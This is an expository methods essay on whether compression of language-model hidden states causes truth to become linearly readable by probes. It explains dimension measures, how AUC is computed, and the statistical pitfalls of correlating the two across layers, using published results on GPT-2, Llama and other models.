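# Testing whether representation compression causes linearly readable truth signals

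## Compression, truth signals and the claim that one causes the other

Researchers who study the internals of language models often find that the vectors a model computes occupy fewer dimensions in later layers, a change this section calls "compression". They also often find that a linear classifier trained on vectors from later layers is better at telling true statements from false ones than one trained on earlier layers. When the two changes coincide, one possible explanation is that compression makes truth easier to detect. This may be right, but nearly every term in the claim needs a precise definition before anyone can test it.

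### Hidden states and layers

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assign each token a starting vector, and update these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so the vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus the outputs of those 20 layers. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer.

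The vector has the same number of entries at every layer of a given model, ranging from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. No single entry has a meaning of its own, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for information in directions, which are weighted mixtures of entries.

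Each layer's attention component also moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the full stop ending a sentence can reflect everything that came before, and many experiments on truth take their vectors from that position.

### Linear probes and AUC

A probe is a classifier trained on a language model's hidden states to predict some property of the text. The language model has already finished its training and only supplies the hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this separation as the method's main limitation, because a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. A linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products.

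Training a probe on truth requires labelled statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built many of theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and also used translations of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. By "truth" they meant plain factuality, and they kept these statements simple enough that the models had very probably learned the relevant facts. Otherwise, a probe might fail only because the model had not learned the fact.

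Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They run every training statement through the model, store the hidden state h at the final token of one layer, and subtract the average μ over all training statements. Then they fit a weight vector w so that

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ only squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is that layer's truth direction, and the procedure starts afresh at the next layer. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, which makes 32 separate probes. Marks and Tegmark also tried a shortcut that needs no fitting at all: subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from the average of the true ones, and use the difference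 as w. It classified about as well as the fitted probes.

A more flexible probe might score higher, but the score would be harder to interpret. Belinkov recounts that Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do far better on the real labels than on the random ones. For non-linear probes the gap tended to be small, so part of their success on the real labels may also have come from memorising.

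The usual score for a probe is the AUC (AUROC in some papers), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", which helps when comparing layers whose scores are on different scales.

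A probe with an AUC well below 0.5 has still picked up a signal, but it tends to rank false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and then tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements. On the negated ones, their AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. The probes had picked up a feature that matches truth in plain statements and runs opposite to it in negated ones, perhaps how strongly the city and country are associated. This reversal was gone by the middle layers.

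### What researchers have found about truth signals

A truth signal is whatever pattern in the hidden states lets a linear probe succeed at this task. The term covers two easily confused cases, since the probe may predict whether a statement written by someone else is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. A result about one case may not hold for the other.

There is now little doubt that such signals exist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and their probes scored above 0.95 within each kind. The signals often occupy few dimensions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found in 11 models that a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions was enough to capture the signal. The layer where the signal appears depends on the task. Poulis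 and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts about cities was readable by the early to middle layers, while the truth of arithmetic equations emerged much later.

Truth probes transfer unevenly between datasets. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on any one of their five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. But these probes reached an AUC of only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. In another of their datasets, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on that data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. A probe trained on all the data at once did well everywhere, so some shared direction must exist, even if training on one dataset often misses it. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical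 Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes had trouble with negation and with a change of corpus, but that a change of register did little harm. A high AUC on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth in general.

### Truth is not confidence

A model can be confidently wrong, but a probe that tracks its confidence can look like one that tracks truth when the two agree, as they often do. For plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. The correlation was −0.63 when those statements were negated, and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false.

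A model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its own answers are correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and about 0.86 for incorrect ones, with heavy overlap, and the five most confident fabrications were all near 0.95. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examines a different quantity, the confidence a model reports, and finds that it tracks whether the model will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly at right angles.

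In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's multiple-choice answers into a grid of confident or uncertain against correct or incorrect. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many narrow features, to see which features differed between the cells. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features differed only with uncertainty, 255 only with incorrectness and 102 with both. The exact split should be treated with some caution, because when they moved the cut-off for "confident" to the median, only 7.5% of the 255 incorrectness-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others joined the mixed group. The grid is still a good template for test data, because a detector of confidence and a detector of truth must disagree on the confident but incorrect answers.

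Question difficulty can mislead in a similar way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe comparing answers to different questions can succeed by detecting which questions are hard. Comparing two answers to the same question prevents this by holding difficulty constant.

### What compression means

It takes three numbers to locate a grain of dust in a room. If the dust has settled on a hanging bedsheet, two numbers are enough to locate each grain almost exactly, even if the sheet sags a little, because every grain lies on or very near the sheet. Similarly, hidden states sit in a space with thousands of dimensions but lie on or near a surface that may have only dozens. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the space had 8,192 dimensions and the hidden states effectively used fewer than 100.

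Compression means that a set of hidden states occupies fewer dimensions in a later layer than in an earlier one, while the space itself stays the same size. The number of dimensions depends on which inputs are in the set. A thousand sentences about cities will probably occupy fewer than a thousand sentences from an encyclopedia. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a layer can reduce the number by cancelling what earlier layers added. It can also add something so large along a few directions that the rest hardly counts. Some measures of dimension will register both as compression, although they are quite different changes.

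Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for the pattern in 28 models that were answering multiple-choice questions. Typically, dimension was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. In most of the models, it peaked close to the layer where confident predictions began. This is a correlation with commitment to an answer, not with truth, and researchers could easily mistake one for the other if confidence and correctness coincide in their experiment. Dimension estimates also need careful interpretation. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the common estimators do not recover the representations' true dimension and come closer to measuring how variance spreads over directions.

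### The causal claim, stated exactly

The causal claim is that if someone had made the hidden states at a given layer occupy fewer dimensions and left everything else unchanged, truth would have become easier to read linearly.

Let D be the dimension of the hidden states on some named measure, and A the AUC of a probe trained afresh on those states, always with the same statements and the same number of labels. The claim is then that, for example,

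E[A | do(D = 10)] > E[A | do(D = 40)],

where E is an average and "do" means that an experimenter sets D to that value. A sweep across layers gives a different quantity, E[A | D = 10], the average over layers that happen to have dimension 10. Those layers also sit at a different depth, and more computation has gone into them.

Keeping everything else unchanged is difficult because lowering the dimension of a set of vectors changes the vectors themselves. Suppose truth varies along one direction, and topic and wording vary along thirty others. Removing the variation along twenty of those thirty would leave a probe with less noise to fit, and would probably improve its score when there are few labels. Removing the variation along the truth direction would also lower D, but it would reduce the probe's score to 0.5. A fair test therefore needs a rule for choosing which directions to remove that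 doesn't use the truth labels. Otherwise, the experimenter would be building the result into the test.

"Easier to read" also has two meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. It can mean that the best possible linear probe improves, or that a probe needs fewer labels to get close to the best. Linearly projecting hidden states after the network has computed them can only reduce the number of labels needed. It cannot improve the best probe, because for a projection P and a probe w on the projected states, w · (Ph) = (Pᵀw) · h, so the probe Pᵀw on the original states gives the same scores. A network that compresses non-linearly as part of its own computation could improve the best probe by separating classes that no flat boundary separated before.

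Steering experiments address a separate causal question, whether the model uses its truth signal. A model could rely heavily on a truth direction that compression did not cause. At least one detailed account of how such a direction might arise does not start from compression. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on text in which true statements tend to appear beside other true ones. The models memorised individual facts early in training and only later came to separate true from false linearly, which helped them predict the text that followed.

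### Why the answer matters

A link between compression and truth signals could help in choosing which layer of a network to use for a truth detector. The usual method is to train probes at many layers and keep the best. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects its detection layer this way, by cross-validated AUC. This takes labelled data, and the chosen layer may not suit other data, since Poulis and colleagues found no single layer that was best for all their tasks. The dimension of hidden states can be measured without labels, so a rule such as "probe where the dimension has fallen" would let people choose a layer without labelled data. A reliable correlation would justify the rule, but people would want to apply it to new models and new kinds of text, where a correlation that comes from some shared cause may fail without warning.

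A correlation between compression and readable truth signals is not enough to guide training. If lower dimension makes truth easier to read, developers could push models towards low-rank representations (ones that use few directions) and expect them to be easier to monitor for statements that the model itself represents as false. If it does not, this would restrict the model without making it easier to monitor, and might remove the truth signal. Training can change these signals. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual kinds of truth and tested them on answers given to please a user. The probes scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which had undergone further training.

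An experimenter first chooses a measure of dimension and records it beside the AUC at every layer, then looks at how the two vary together and what else changes over the same layers. The experimenter should then write down the rival explanations and the result each predicts, because it is easy to make an explanation fit results that are already known. Intervening is worthwhile only after these steps. The experimenter can hold the dimension fixed, change it in a trained model, or change it during training.

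## Choosing a measure of compression

Whether a layer compresses its input can depend on which measure a researcher picks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that matrix entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, and took the dip as a sign of compression. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated intrinsic dimension in several models, including a larger Pythia, and found that it peaks in the early to middle layers. Both groups looked at the tokens of single prompts. Differences in their models and texts may explain part of the disagreement, but the two measures can disagree even on identical data. An experimenter who doesn't choose a measure in advance can try several and report whichever falls where the AUC rises.

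### Intrinsic dimension, from distances between neighbours

If points are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them makes it contain about four times as many points. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball gives about eight times as many, and in d dimensions about 2^d times as many. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use this relationship in reverse, estimating d from the distances between neighbouring points.

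The Levina–Bickel estimator starts from one hidden state x and its k nearest neighbours, at distances T₁ to T_k:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]^(−1), with the sum over j = 1 to k−1.

If the points around x are evenly scattered, the average logarithm is about 1/d, so its inverse is about d. The experimenter computes an estimate for each hidden state and then averages the estimates. Joshi and colleagues give two ways to average them, and the results can differ a lot. If half the states have a local dimension of 5 and half have 20, the arithmetic mean is 12.5 and the harmonic mean is 8.

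TwoNN needs only the two nearest neighbours. Given the distance to the second, the first is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so the chance that it is less than half as far away is 1/2^d. More generally,

P(T₂/T₁ > m) = m^(−d).

Half of all points on a line have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The estimate is the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances. If a quarter of the ratios exceed 2, for example, d is log 4 / log 2 = 2. A generalisation called GRIDE compares the distances to farther neighbours, usually the k-th and the 2k-th.

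All three estimators can handle a curved surface because they use only short distances. But they assume that points are evenly scattered within each neighbourhood, so the size of the neighbourhood matters. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that noise hides the true dimension in very small neighbourhoods and curvature distorts it in large ones. For each model, corpus and layer, they varied the neighbourhood size and picked a value by eye from a range where the estimate hardly changed. TwoNN doesn't allow this because its neighbourhood size is fixed, and that size is small enough for noise to be a problem. Viswanathan and colleagues tried neighbours out to the 256th and chose to compare the second with the fourth. In their data, the density stayed roughly constant only up to about 20 neighbours.

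### Participation ratio, effective rank and matrix entropy, from variance

The other measures use the variance of the whole cloud. Subtract the average hidden state, compute the covariance matrix and take its eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

For eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1, the sum is 4 and the sum of squares is 4, so PR = 16/4 = 4. For 7, 1, 1, 1, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 49 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 52, so PR = 100/52, or about 1.9. Both clouds need four coordinates, but in the second, one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each.

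Matrix entropy turns the eigenvalues into shares, p = λ/Σλ, and computes

S_α = (1/(1−α)) · log Σ p^α,

which becomes −Σ p log p as α approaches 1, the version Skean and colleagues mostly use. It is zero when one direction has all the variance and highest when every direction has the same amount. Taking exp(S) turns it into a number of dimensions, and with α = 2 this number is exactly the participation ratio. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is also the exponential of an entropy, but its shares come from the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Large directions therefore dominate it less.

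| Measure | Eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 3.6 |
| exp(matrix entropy), α → 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.9 |

Under these definitions, effective rank is always at least the exponential of matrix entropy. Skean and colleagues state the inequality the other way round, so they may be using a different definition. Anyone comparing published numbers should check which formula was used and whether the mean was subtracted from the hidden states. The matrix entropy formula in *Layer by Layer* does not subtract it, so a mean far from zero counts as one very large direction.

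### A line that fills a hundred dimensions

These variance measures don't account for curvature. For example, suppose a closed curve in 100 dimensions has coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t, sin 50t. A single number, t, fixes the position of a point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If t is uniform between 0 and 2π, each coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated. All 100 eigenvalues are then 1/2, and PR = 50²/25 = 100. An estimator based on neighbours would give a value close to 1, but only with enough points. With a few dozen, the gaps between neighbours would be larger than the bends in the curve, and the estimate would be much too high.

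A layer can change the participation ratio by stretching or bending the data, without changing the intrinsic dimension. Stretching a round four-dimensional cloud until its eigenvalues are 7, 1, 1, 1 roughly halves the participation ratio, while bending a straight line into new directions raises it. The intrinsic dimension stays at 4 for the cloud and 1 for the line.

The participation ratio is probably the better primary measure for a question about linear probes. A linear probe on the curve above assigns a weight to each of 100 directions, whatever the curve's intrinsic dimension. Experimenters can also lower the participation ratio directly by removing or shrinking directions, but they have no comparably simple way to set the intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is still worth measuring because much of the published evidence uses it.

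### Tokens of one prompt or last tokens of many

All of these formulas apply to a cloud of hidden states, and researchers use two different kinds. A within-prompt cloud has one hidden state for every token of a single text. An across-prompt cloud has one hidden state for each of many texts, usually at the last token. Truth probes use across-prompt clouds, with one vector per statement, so this is the cloud whose compression might help them. Papers on matrix entropy usually report the within-prompt cloud. Skean and colleagues also compute a "dataset entropy" across prompts, but they first average the hidden states of each prompt's tokens, whereas a probe at the last token uses only that token's hidden state.

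Experiments with shuffled text show how much the choice of tokens matters. Cheng and colleagues measured the last tokens of 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens each and found that shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension in the middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues measured all 1,024 tokens of one prompt at a time and found that shuffling raised it. Both used GRIDE and tested Llama-3-8B, so neither the estimator nor the model explains the reversal. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute it to the different sets of tokens. Tokens in a coherent text share content, which keeps their hidden states near a common surface, and the dimension rises when shuffling removes much of that content. The last tokens of many coherent texts can differ in all the ways the texts differ in meaning, so shuffling lowers their dimension by leaving the model much less meaning to extract.

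The participation ratio, a different measure, supports this reading. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, computed it across 1,000 sequences and found that ordered text tended to occupy more dimensions than shuffled text, as Cheng and colleagues had found. They also found that the ratio's profile across layers depends on which token is used. When they used the full stop at the end of every sequence, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then settled. When they used the fourth token from the end, which varies between sequences, the profile was broader and often had several peaks. Full stops all enter the network as the same vector, so their representations start with almost no spread and separate as attention brings in context. Many truth datasets consist of statements that end in a full stop, so an early rise in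 dimension at that token is almost guaranteed.

### What else moves an estimate

Small samples make the participation ratio too low. For a round Gaussian cloud with n samples and true dimension D, it is roughly 1/(1/D + 1/n). With 100 samples, a true dimension of 100 gives an estimate of about 50 and a true dimension of 10 gives about 9, so a tenfold fall across layers would look like a five- or sixfold one. Using the same n at every layer makes the comparison fairer but still understates the fall. In a within-prompt cloud, the sample size is the length of the prompt. Skean and colleagues found that longer prompts had higher raw entropy, and Viswanathan and colleagues cut every prompt to the same length to avoid this kind of bias.

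Rescaling individual coordinates or vectors can also change these dimensions, although multiplying all hidden states by the same number does not. Suppose 100 uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1, so that PR is 100. Raising the variance of one coordinate to 1,000 lowers PR to 1.2. That coordinate would also dominate the distances between neighbours. Cho and colleagues had this problem with a classifier that assigns each hidden state to the nearer of two class averages. Its AUC was 0.47 on raw GPT-2 hidden states and 0.72 after they rescaled every coordinate to the same variance.

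Haim and McNamee instead scaled each vector to the same length, because outliers distort the participation ratio. The trends stayed much the same, and the estimates for one model, Mistral, became more stable. Scaling vectors discards their length, which may carry information, while the effect of scaling coordinates depends on the model's axes. In a within-prompt cloud, a whole token can also be an outlier. A single hidden state with an enormous norm, called a massive activation and usually found at the first token, can lower matrix entropy on its own.

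Pooling true and false items is a more serious problem, because it can produce the expected result as an artifact of the measurement. Suppose the true and false statements each form a round cloud with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1, and their averages lie 4.9 apart along one of the four directions. Pooling equal numbers of each adds a quarter of the squared distance, about 6, to the variance in that direction. The pooled eigenvalues are then 7, 1, 1, 1, and the participation ratio drops from 4 to 1.9 only because the classes are further apart. The same separation raises the probe's AUC. A pooled participation ratio can therefore fall because the truth signal has grown, which is the reverse of the causal claim. If there was little variance along the truth direction to begin with, a modest separation can raise the participation ratio instead. Computing the participation ratio within each class removes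 this problem.

Cho and colleagues pooled correct and incorrect answers when they estimated intrinsic dimension. Their main dataset also pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so a hidden state's nearest neighbour may often be that of the paired answer, with the hidden states for every other question much further away. Such a gap would lower a neighbour-based estimate.

### The cloud has more dimensions than the truth signal

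The number of dimensions a cloud occupies differs from the number that help separate its two classes. In the models that Cho and colleagues tested, the whole cloud had an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 at the layer where probes worked best. Using a different method, partial least squares, they found that 2 to 8 dimensions were enough for the truth signal. In a third test, on five of the models, they swapped parts of the hidden states between correct and incorrect answers to see how many dimensions it took to flip a classifier's prediction. The best result came with 5 or fewer dimensions.

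The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show that the truth signal takes up about half of the cloud. Intrinsic dimension counts coordinates along a surface that may be curved, while partial least squares counts straight directions, and a surface with intrinsic dimension 10 can extend over hundreds of those. The two counts can also change independently, since a cloud can shrink with or without losing the truth direction.

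Some researchers have also used dimension to score individual items. Yin and colleagues proposed that the local intrinsic dimension around an answer indicates whether it is truthful. When Cho and colleagues tried this on nine models, the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.58. This is evidence against using dimension to detect truth, but the test compares items within a layer, so it doesn't test whether lower dimension in a layer makes truth easier to read.

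### Typical depth profiles

The usual description is that dimension rises early and falls later. It fits some combinations of measure and cloud much better than others.

| Source | Measure | Cloud | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | GRIDE | Last tokens of many prompts | Peak from about layer 7 to layer 20 of 32 in most models, with a second, usually smaller peak near the end |
| Joshi and colleagues | Levina–Bickel, TwoNN, GRIDE | Last tokens of many prompts | Rise and fall in MLP outputs, smoother change in the residual stream |
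| Cho and colleagues | Levina–Bickel | Last tokens, correct and incorrect answers pooled | Fall from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 at the best layer for probing |
| Haim and McNamee | Participation ratio | Final full stops of many texts | Early rise and fall, then stable |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | GRIDE | Tokens of one prompt | Peak in early to middle layers |
| Skean and colleagues | Matrix entropy | Tokens of one prompt | Dip in the middle layers of Pythia |

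The hump that Joshi and colleagues describe is clearest in the outputs of the MLP, the component of each layer that processes each token separately. Truth probes usually use vectors from the residual stream, where the change was smoother and closer to one-directional. A sharp peak in MLP outputs is therefore weak evidence about the vectors a truth probe uses.

Cho and colleagues describe their profile both as a steady fall and as a curve that peaks at 10–20% of depth, which do not quite agree. Their figures for the smallest GPT-2 are 24.3, 18.7, 14.2, 11.5 and 8.9 at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of depth. Measurements at these depths would miss a peak at 10–20%, so both descriptions could be true of the same model.

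Dimension can also grow again near the output. In Mistral-7B, Cho and colleagues found that it rises from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last few layers, which they attribute to the model preparing to choose a word from its vocabulary. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that matrix entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high, drops sharply and then climbs to a peak around layer 27 of 32. The claim that later layers compress is therefore too vague to test, and a prediction should specify the layers between which dimension should fall.

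Training can also move the measures in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of last-token states rose at every layer over the course of Pythia's training, while Skean and colleagues found that the within-prompt entropy of Pythia's middle layers steadily fell. Whether training appears to compress a model's representations can therefore depend on the measure used.

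### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about compression only if the paper gives the following details:

- **Hidden states:** which token they come from, whether that token is the same in every prompt, and whether they come from the residual stream or from one component's output.
- **Primary measure:** its exact formula, including whether the mean was subtracted, and a statement that the choice came before anyone looked at the AUC. A second measure from the other family should stand beside it.
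- **Neighbourhoods:** for intrinsic dimension, the number of neighbours, the kind of average, and a plot of the estimate against neighbourhood size.
- **Sample size:** the number of items at each layer, and the estimate from a random half of them, which gives an idea of the bias.
- **Scaling:** results before and after any normalisation, and the share of variance in the largest coordinate.
- **Classes:** the dimension of true items, of false items and of both together.
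- **Useful dimensions:** a separate count of the directions that help a probe tell the classes apart.
- **Depth:** the estimate at every layer, including the last few, even if the claim is about only some of them.

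## What correlations across layers can and cannot show

Cho and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension and truth-probe AUC across the layers of the same models, which is probably the most direct evidence on whether the two change together. They found that layers with lower dimension tend to have higher probe AUC. The causal claim predicts this, but so does almost any other account of how a network's representations develop with depth.

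### The correlation in 11 models

The 11 models come from five families and range from 124 million parameters (the smallest GPT-2) to 14 billion (Qwen2.5-14B). The text came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that target common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues fed in each question followed by one of the supplied answers, instead of having the models generate their own, a procedure called teacher forcing. They took the hidden state at the last token. At every layer they trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then tested it on held-out questions. The AUC at the best layer was between 0.80 and 0.97.

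Scores can be much lower on a model's own answers than on answers supplied to it. On a different set of multiple-choice questions, the detector scored 0.957 on answers supplied to Qwen2-7B and only 0.688 on the model's own answers.

Cho and colleagues estimated dimension with the Levina–Bickel estimator, averaged over neighbourhoods of 5 to 20 points. Dimension fell from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 at the best layer (see the table of depth profiles in the previous section). Its correlation with AUC was r = −0.43, so a linear fit explains about 18% (0.43²) of the variance in AUC. They report a p-value below 0.001. With only 11 points, the p-value would be about 0.19, so the points are presumably layers, which the p-value treats as independent observations.

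Cho and colleagues conclude that low dimension is "necessary but not sufficient" for a good probe. A weak correlation counts against sufficiency. But low dimension is necessary only if no layer with a high dimension has a high AUC. One clear exception would refute this, however strong the correlation, and an r of −0.43 does not rule out exceptions.

Mistral-7B is the model to check for a layer where dimension is high but truth is still linearly readable. Its best probe is at layer 23 of 32, and dimension climbs steeply in the last few layers. If probes in those last layers still scored close to the model's best AUC of 0.92, low dimension would not be necessary. Cho and colleagues report that this rise in dimension does not improve classification, which leaves open whether it makes classification worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, another of their models, AUC fell only from 0.92 at layer 16 to 0.87 at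 layer 31, so late layers can keep most of the signal, at least in that model.

### Three GPT-2 models at five depths

For the three GPT-2 models, Cho and colleagues published AUC and dimension side by side at five depths.

| Model | Quantity | 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AUC | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.772 |
| GPT-2 | Dimension | 24.3 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
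| GPT-2-Medium | AUC | 0.614 | 0.652 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2-Medium | Dimension | 32.1 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-2-Large | AUC | 0.598 | 0.661 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.812 |
| GPT-2-Large | Dimension | 41.2 | 28.9 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

AUC rises monotonically in the two larger models, but in the smallest it drops from 0.704 to 0.670 between 50% and 75% of depth, while dimension continues to fall. The caption describes a monotonic rise in all three.

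Cho and colleagues do not report correlations for the separate models. The correlations from here on are not theirs, but readers can check them against the table. Across the five depths, AUC and dimension correlate at −0.83 in GPT-2, −0.98 in GPT-2-Medium and −0.99 in GPT-2-Large.

Dimension and AUC both follow depth closely, so these apparently strong results may reflect that shared trend. If compression makes truth readable, a layer with a lower dimension than expected for its depth should also have a higher AUC than expected for its depth.

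To check this for GPT-2, fit one straight line to its AUC and another to its dimension. The AUC rises by 0.0302 for every quarter of the network, and dimension falls by 3.8. Subtracting the lines leaves these remainders:

| Depth | AUC | Line | Remainder | Dimension | Line | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.632 | 0.625 | +0.007 | 24.3 | 23.1 | +1.2 |
| 25% | 0.648 | 0.655 | −0.007 | 18.7 | 19.3 | −0.6 |
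| 50% | 0.704 | 0.685 | +0.019 | 14.2 | 15.5 | −1.3 |
| 75% | 0.670 | 0.715 | −0.045 | 11.5 | 11.7 | −0.2 |
| 100% | 0.772 | 0.746 | +0.026 | 8.9 | 7.9 | +1.0 |

Call the AUC remainders a and the dimension remainders b. Their correlation is

r = Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²) = 0.0239 / √(0.00321 × 4.53) ≈ +0.20.

The same steps give a very strong positive correlation for GPT-2-Medium (+0.98) and a very strong negative one for GPT-2-Large (−0.93), while the third size of the same model gives a weak positive one.

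None of the three correlations is strong evidence of a relationship. Each uses five points with one trend removed, which leaves two degrees of freedom. With so few, and normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely when there is no relationship, so a value at least as far from zero as 0.93 turns up 7% of the time. The deviations from the trend are also tiny. In GPT-2-Medium and GPT-2-Large, every AUC is within 0.01 of its trend line, while in the paper's main results the AUC of these two models varied by about 0.02 between cross-validation folds. Much of the remaining variation may therefore be noise.

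Taking the logarithm of dimension before fitting the line reverses two of the three signs. The log scale treats a fall from 40 to 20 as equal to a fall from 20 to 10, which is a reasonable choice. The three correlations become −0.45, −0.84 and −0.56, with GPT-2 changing from weakly positive to negative and GPT-2-Medium from +0.98 to −0.84. All three signs now agree with the causal claim, which supports it slightly, but an analyst who chose the scale after seeing the results could have reported either answer.

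### Why any two trends correlate

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called strong correlations between unrelated series "nonsense-correlations". His best-known example used the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the country's death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of about 0.95. A falling series is mostly above its average in the early years and below it in the late ones, so any two falling series are high and low in mostly the same years, whatever made them fall. If one rises while the other falls, one is mostly high when the other is low, and r is near −1.

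The dimension of one model's hidden states cannot affect a probe on another model. Correlating one model's dimension with another's AUC in the GPT-2 table therefore shows how much correlation depth can produce without any causal link.

| | AUC of GPT-2 | AUC of Medium | AUC of Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of GPT-2 | −0.83 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Dimension of Medium | −0.82 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Dimension of Large | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |

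The correlation between dimension and AUC averages −0.93 when both come from the same model and −0.92 when they come from different models. GPT-2-Medium's dimension correlates more strongly with GPT-2-Large's AUC (−0.999) than with GPT-2-Medium's own (−0.978). Compression in one model cannot cause a truth signal in another, so correlations of this size are no evidence for the causal claim. The claim could still be true, because compression could cause the signal in all three models and follow a similar pattern across their layers.

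Neighbouring layers also repeat much of the same information. Each layer adds only one update to the residual stream, so dimension and AUC usually change little from one layer to the next. Cho and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained at different layers and found an average similarity of 0.81 between pairs of layers in the last 30% of the network, so results from ten of these layers are far from independent.

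A standard approximation for the number of independent observations in a pair of series is

n_eff ≈ n · (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of each series with itself one layer later. If both are 0.9, a 32-layer model supplies about 3.4 independent observations. The usual formula for a p-value would assume 32.

Pooling layers from several models raises the apparent sample size further and gives an r that mixes the relationship within models with the relationship between them. In the GPT-2 table, the three model sizes have average dimensions of 15.5, 19.1 and 23.6 over the five depths, and average AUCs of 0.685, 0.699 and 0.712. Dimension and AUC therefore have an almost perfect positive correlation between models, but a strongly negative one within each model.

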